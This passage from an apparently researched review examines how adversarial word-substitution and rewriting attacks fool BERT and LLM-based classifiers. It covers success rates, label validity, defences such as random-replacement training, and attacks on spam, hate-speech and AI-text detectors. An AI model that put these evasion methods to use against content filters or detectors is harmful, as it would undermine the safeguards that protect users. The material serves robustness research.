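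Experiments with the 2026 attack *LBA* extend this to news topics, which the earlier surveys of labels did not cover. GPT-4o classified each altered text that had fooled BERT, as well as the unaltered texts. The table's last column multiplies the success rate by the share of altered texts that GPT-4o still put in the original class.

| Dataset | Success rate | Original label given, altered texts | Original label given, unaltered texts | Label-filtered rate |
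|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 90.7% | 66.2% | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| AG News | 78.0% | 87.4% | 89.4% | 68.2% |
| Yelp | 97.1% | 94.7% | 98.4% | 92.0% |
| IMDB | 87.3% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 80.2% |

On AG News, GPT-4o recognised the original topic of the altered items almost as often as that of the unaltered ones. Most of BERT's changed predictions on that dataset were therefore probably mistakes, even if the items no longer reported the same facts. Ten volunteers who labelled samples of 50 altered texts gave similar results, with 70.4% agreement on MR and 90.6% on IMDB.

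The premise that altered texts keep their original label is much weaker for short reviews. GPT-4o gave only about two thirds of the altered MR sentences their original label. The premise is weaker still for BAE, because readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey gave its texts their original label only 55.4% of the time.

The word "fragile" also needs care, because a 90% success rate means that a search found a misleading version of 90% of the texts, not that 90% of altered versions mislead the classifier. Hauser and colleagues made eight versions of each Yelp review, replacing a random 40% of the words in each (apart from stop words) with roughly similar ones, and added up BERT's scores for the eight versions. Without special training for this, BERT classified 94.5% of the reviews correctly, compared with 97.3% when no words were replaced. On AG News, its accuracy fell further, from 94.6%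 to 87.9%.

BERT is thus fairly robust to random changes but not to changes that a search has selected to fool it. This may be partly because attacks tend to insert rare words. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler removed had occurred 736 times in the training data, while the median word it inserted had occurred 18 times. That helps to explain BERT's mistakes, but BERT should still recognise a sports report that contains an unusual word.

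### The argument that BERT is robust

The opposing argument can be set out in the same way:

1. Between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning of the text.
2. A changed prediction on such a text is not a failure of the classifier.
3. Attacks that have to choose better substitutes mostly fail.

The lower rates imply that BERT is robust. The strongest evidence comes from the strictest thresholds that Hauser and colleagues tried, under which TextFooler succeeded on only 7.5% of AG News items and 11.1% of Yelp reviews. After they retrained BERT with random word replacements, the rates fell to 4.5% and 2.9%. Their abstract draws a milder conclusion than their title, that BERT is "a lot more robust than research on attacks suggests", and the evidence supports that comparison well.

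The claim that BERT is robust in absolute terms is harder to defend. An attack can destroy a text's original meaning without changing its correct label, so many of the successes that a meaning filter removes are still mistakes by the classifier. The *LBA* results on AG News are a good example.

A failed attack also does not prove that a text has no valid adversarial example. TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, probably missed few of the adversarial examples its constraints allowed, but those constraints exclude some good synonyms, and word substitution is only one way to rephrase a sentence. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current synonym substitution attacks" and say that BERT's robustness to careful paraphrases remains unknown.

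Certified robustness would be stronger evidence. One technique, interval bound propagation, calculates how far a model's scores could move under every permitted combination of word swaps. If the correct class has the highest score throughout that range, no permitted combination can change the prediction. Hauser and colleagues noted in 2021 that such methods did not yet scale to large models and datasets. A certificate also covers only the permitted swaps, so it would still depend on a good list of synonyms.

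Even the lower success rates show a weakness. Constrained searches have succeeded against BERT at rates from about 5% to more than 40%, depending on the constraints and how validity was judged. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, BERT misclassified 5.4% of the unaltered AG News items. If an attack succeeded on 10% of the remaining items, the total error rate would rise to about 15%. If it succeeded on 40%, the total would be about 43%. Hauser and colleagues write that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis would be worth far more than one of 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

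### What an attacker needs to preserve

The filters described so far test whether an example shows a mistake by the classifier. A security assessment also has to consider whether the altered text still serves the attacker's purpose. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker has to preserve. Its examples come mostly from images, video and sound.

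| Type of input | What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with no change that a person could detect | A photograph with tiny changes to its pixels |
| Content-preserving change | The content of a given input | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The appearance of a genuine input | A voicemail that contains a hidden command for a voice assistant |
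| Content-constrained input | A payload, in any form | Malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Any input that produces the desired result |

Viewers of the illegal stream are on the attacker's side. They will put up with a cropped picture or a film of somebody's television, as long as they can follow the match. But a person who receives a voicemail might become suspicious if it sounded strange.

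A garbled spam message may still sell its product if the reader can find the offer and the address. Such a message would fail a test of grammar and perhaps one of exact meaning, so a strict validity filter would understate the risk from spammers. But the message must keep its offer, because an edit that turned it into harmless chat would earn the spammer nothing, even though it would get past the spam filter.

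An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they can choose the starting text. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish a spammer who must deliver one particular message from one who is content to deliver any message. Suppose that an attack works on 10% of messages and that the outcomes are independent. The spammer with one particular message has a 10% chance of success. The spammer who can use any message could prepare 20 different ones and have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one through.

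These distinctions also weaken the security case for the original attacks. Gilmer and colleagues mainly complain that papers on defences rarely identify a real attacker who is limited to small changes. Someone who can write a new message doesn't need to swap synonyms in an old one. Success rates for synonym substitution, whether high or low, therefore don't establish whether a classifier such as a spam filter is safe in practice. They are better evidence of how a classifier uses words, which Gilmer and colleagues accept as a separate reason to study adversarial examples.

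### Defences that reward the wrong behaviour

Invalid examples can make a worse classifier look more robust. Suppose an attack alters 100 texts, and 30 of them now belong to a different class. A classifier that labels every text correctly will change 30 predictions, which gives the attack a success rate of 30%. If a classifier instead keeps all its old predictions, the attack's success rate will be zero, even though those 30 texts are now labeled wrong. Training can make this error more common. After Chen and colleagues trained BERT with random synonym swaps, it missed more of the real changes caused by antonyms.

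Adversarial training on invalid examples can teach a model to misclassify text. In its simplest form, developers attack the training texts, add the successful examples to the training data and train the model again. Each altered text keeps its original label. If an attack changed "best" to "worst" in a positive review, the model learns to classify the now negative review as positive.

The corrected results of Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey imply that about 4% to 7% of TextFooler's texts would be mislabeled, compared with at least 43% of BAE's. Training on BAE's examples would therefore be much riskier.

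Morris and colleagues compared training on adversarial examples from TextFooler with training on those from TFAdjusted, a stricter version of the attack. From the 9,595 training sentences in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. The researchers added each set to a copy of the original data and trained BERT five times on each dataset, from different random starting points, for ten epochs (passes through the data). TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

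Morris and colleagues then attacked the trained models with both methods, using 1,000 test sentences. Training on either set of examples had not significantly changed the models' robustness. Robustness varied so much between starting points and epochs that a single training run could have suggested an improvement or a decline. Morris and colleagues suspect that this variation explains why Jin and colleagues reported a benefit from adversarial training.

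The experiment does not isolate the effect of validity, because TextFooler's set was also nine times as large. A fairer test would train on equal numbers of valid and invalid examples.

Results from larger datasets are mixed. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on 103,026 TextFooler examples from AG News, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2%. With 179,335 examples from Yelp, the rate rose from 90.5% to 95.1%. They suggest that Yelp is easier to attack, so the examples contain fewer changes and teach the model less.

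### A defence that brought success below 5%

Hauser and colleagues' own defence has two steps. During training, they find the 40% of words that matter most to the prediction, excluding stop words. They replace each with a random word whose vector is similar enough to the original's, favouring the less similar candidates, and add the altered text to the training batch with its label unchanged. This is much faster than attacking every text. Training on AG News took about five and a half hours, compared with 160 hours for a method that generated adversarial examples during training.

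The other step happens when the model classifies a text. The system makes eight versions of the text, each with 40% of the words replaced at random, and adds up the model's scores for each class. The table shows the attacks' success rates. PWWS and BERT-Attack had to meet TextFooler's minimum word similarity of 0.5, which had already made them much weaker.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary BERT | After retraining | Retraining and eight versions |
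|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| AG News | PWWS | 16.4% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| Yelp | PWWS | 33.3% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by less than one percentage point. Hauser and colleagues see the results as a sign that the attacks depend on texts unlike those in BERT's training data.

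However, the attacks searched against the retrained model alone, and only the finished examples went through the eight-version step. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system. They expect the system to remain hard to fool, because the random replacements would make it difficult to find the important words, but they did not test this.

There is good reason to doubt that the rates would stay so low against an attack that could see the combined answer of all eight versions. Attacks stop at the first changed prediction, so many of their examples only just fool the model. In seven of TextFooler's nine successes on Morris and colleagues' small sample of MR reviews, BERT was less than 66% confident in its new answer. A few random changes to such a text could easily restore the original prediction. An attack that could see the combined answer would keep searching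 after finding one of these examples.

Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who sees the attacks first has a large advantage, because any fixed method of producing examples leaves a pattern that a model can learn. That advantage disappears when the attacker can respond to the defence.

Validity also affects the defence's results. In the rates below 5%, every return to the old prediction counts as a success for the defence, even if the edit changed the correct label. On Yelp, for example, restoring a "positive" prediction would be wrong if the attack turned the review into a complaint. The training step could also make BERT more likely to ignore real changes in meaning, since it replaces the words that matter most. The minimum word similarity should keep out most antonyms, but nobody tested whether the retrained model missed more of them. Hauser and colleagues concede that a text with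 40% of its words replaced may not be a valid input, but they chose that figure because the attacks were allowed to replace the same share.

### How papers from 2025 and 2026 report validity

Validity checks have become more common, but some papers still rely on similarity scores. The abstract of *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports a success rate of over 99% while preserving similarity to the original texts. The paper's later analysis gives an overall rate of 97.2%, and the rate against BERT on one rumour-detection task was only 80%.

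In the human check, only 7% of the sampled texts preserved the meaning, and the rest changed it or made no sense. Almost all of the sample came from the fact-checking task and the RoBERTa model. Yet BeamAttack's automatic meaning score in that setting was 0.84 out of 1, and its combined score was the best of the four attacks compared. A changed meaning is especially likely to change the correct answer in fact-checking, because the answer depends on exactly what a claim says.

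The paper deserves credit for publishing this result, although the abstract omits it. It attributes the changed meanings to the masked language model that proposed replacements, and suggests that deleted words caused much of the nonsense.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) introduced a genetic attack called GAversary and measured accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed, USE similarity, queries and running time. None of these measurements shows whether the correct label stayed the same. The table gives the paper's results for BERT on MR, with success rates calculated from the accuracies.

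| Attack | Accuracy after attack (84.2% before) | Success rate | Words changed | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 29.1% | 12.0% | 0.87 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 56.7% | 13.7% | 0.85 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 76.8% | 20.7% | 0.84 |

GAversary changed about 50% more words than BAE, but their similarity scores were nearly the same. Without a validity check, we can't tell how much of GAversary's lead comes from a better search and how much from looser edits. Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for tests where fidelity to the original text matters less, such as those meant to expose as many weaknesses as possible. But an edit that changes the text's correct label does not expose a weakness in the classifier, so even these tests need a label check.

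Individual examples show why different tasks need different criteria for validity. BAE changed a "powerful" piece of film-making to a "short" one, which removed praise from a positive review. In news items, the attacks changed Wednesday to Thursday and replaced Melbourne with other Australian cities. Those edits make a report false but should not change its topic. Singh and colleagues suggest that future attacks could recognise names and leave them unchanged.

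(Their results for BAE also bear on the dispute over its original success rate. On AG News, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 81.6%, a success rate of 14.3%. Hauser and colleagues had found the same rate with the default settings, far below the 96.8% in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark.)

The *LBA* paper, from July 2026, is better on this point because GPT-4o and volunteers checked its labels, although the volunteers' results have no baseline from unaltered texts. It also reports the label results separately from the success rates, so readers have to multiply the two to find out how often the attack caused a real mistake.

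*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tested 36 ways of rewriting texts to fool detectors of AI-written text, with success rates from 42.3% to 78.2%. A rewrite counted as successful if it fooled at least one detector, which is easier than fooling a particular one. The paper reports BERTScore and GPT-4o ratings, as well as a human check in which three people compared 300 pairs of texts and found that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and stayed on topic. It also gives the annotators' agreement beyond chance (kappa of 0.71), which helps readers judge how reliable the human check was. Staying on topic is a looser requirement than keeping the meaning, so the 92% is not comparable with BeamAttack's 7%.

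### Classifiers built from large language models

The validity-filtered success rates described so far are for BERT and other models of its generation. Newer papers report success rates for attacks on larger language models, but without the same validity checks.

*LBA* changed the predictions of LLaMA 2, Vicuna and a small version of GPT-4o. These models classify a text by answering a prompt, without further training on the task. The table compares them with BERT.

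| Victim model | MR, success | MR, words changed | Yelp, success | Yelp, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o, small version | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

The label checks covered only the texts that had fooled BERT. Their results cannot safely be applied to the GPT-4o model, because the attack had to change nearly three times as many words to fool it on Yelp. The texts that fooled it were also less similar to the originals, so a larger share of them may no longer fit their original labels.

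Sultana and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. PromptAttack, an older method that asks a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases, succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts in any test, even with its quality filters switched off. Their own attack, which revises its text over several rounds in response to the target model's answers, succeeded on 47.4% to 96.8% of texts against GPT-4o, depending on the dataset. As with BERT, a guided search succeeded much more often than edits that weren't tailored to the model.

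Hate speech had the highest of these rates. Every successful rewrite had to reach a minimum similarity score from a language model, but a similar text is not necessarily still hateful. If a rewrite softens an insult into ordinary criticism, GPT-4o's changed answer is correct. Distinguishing that case from a real evasion requires checking whether the original label still applies.

Checking whether an attack has changed a text's true label is harder to automate for GPT-4o than for BERT. GPT-4o could help judge attacks on BERT because it is a much stronger classifier. It cannot judge attacks on itself, because an attack succeeds only when GPT-4o changes its label for the text. A closely related model may make the same mistakes. Filtering these attacks by label therefore requires people, or a model that is clearly better at the task and does not share GPT-4o's weaknesses.
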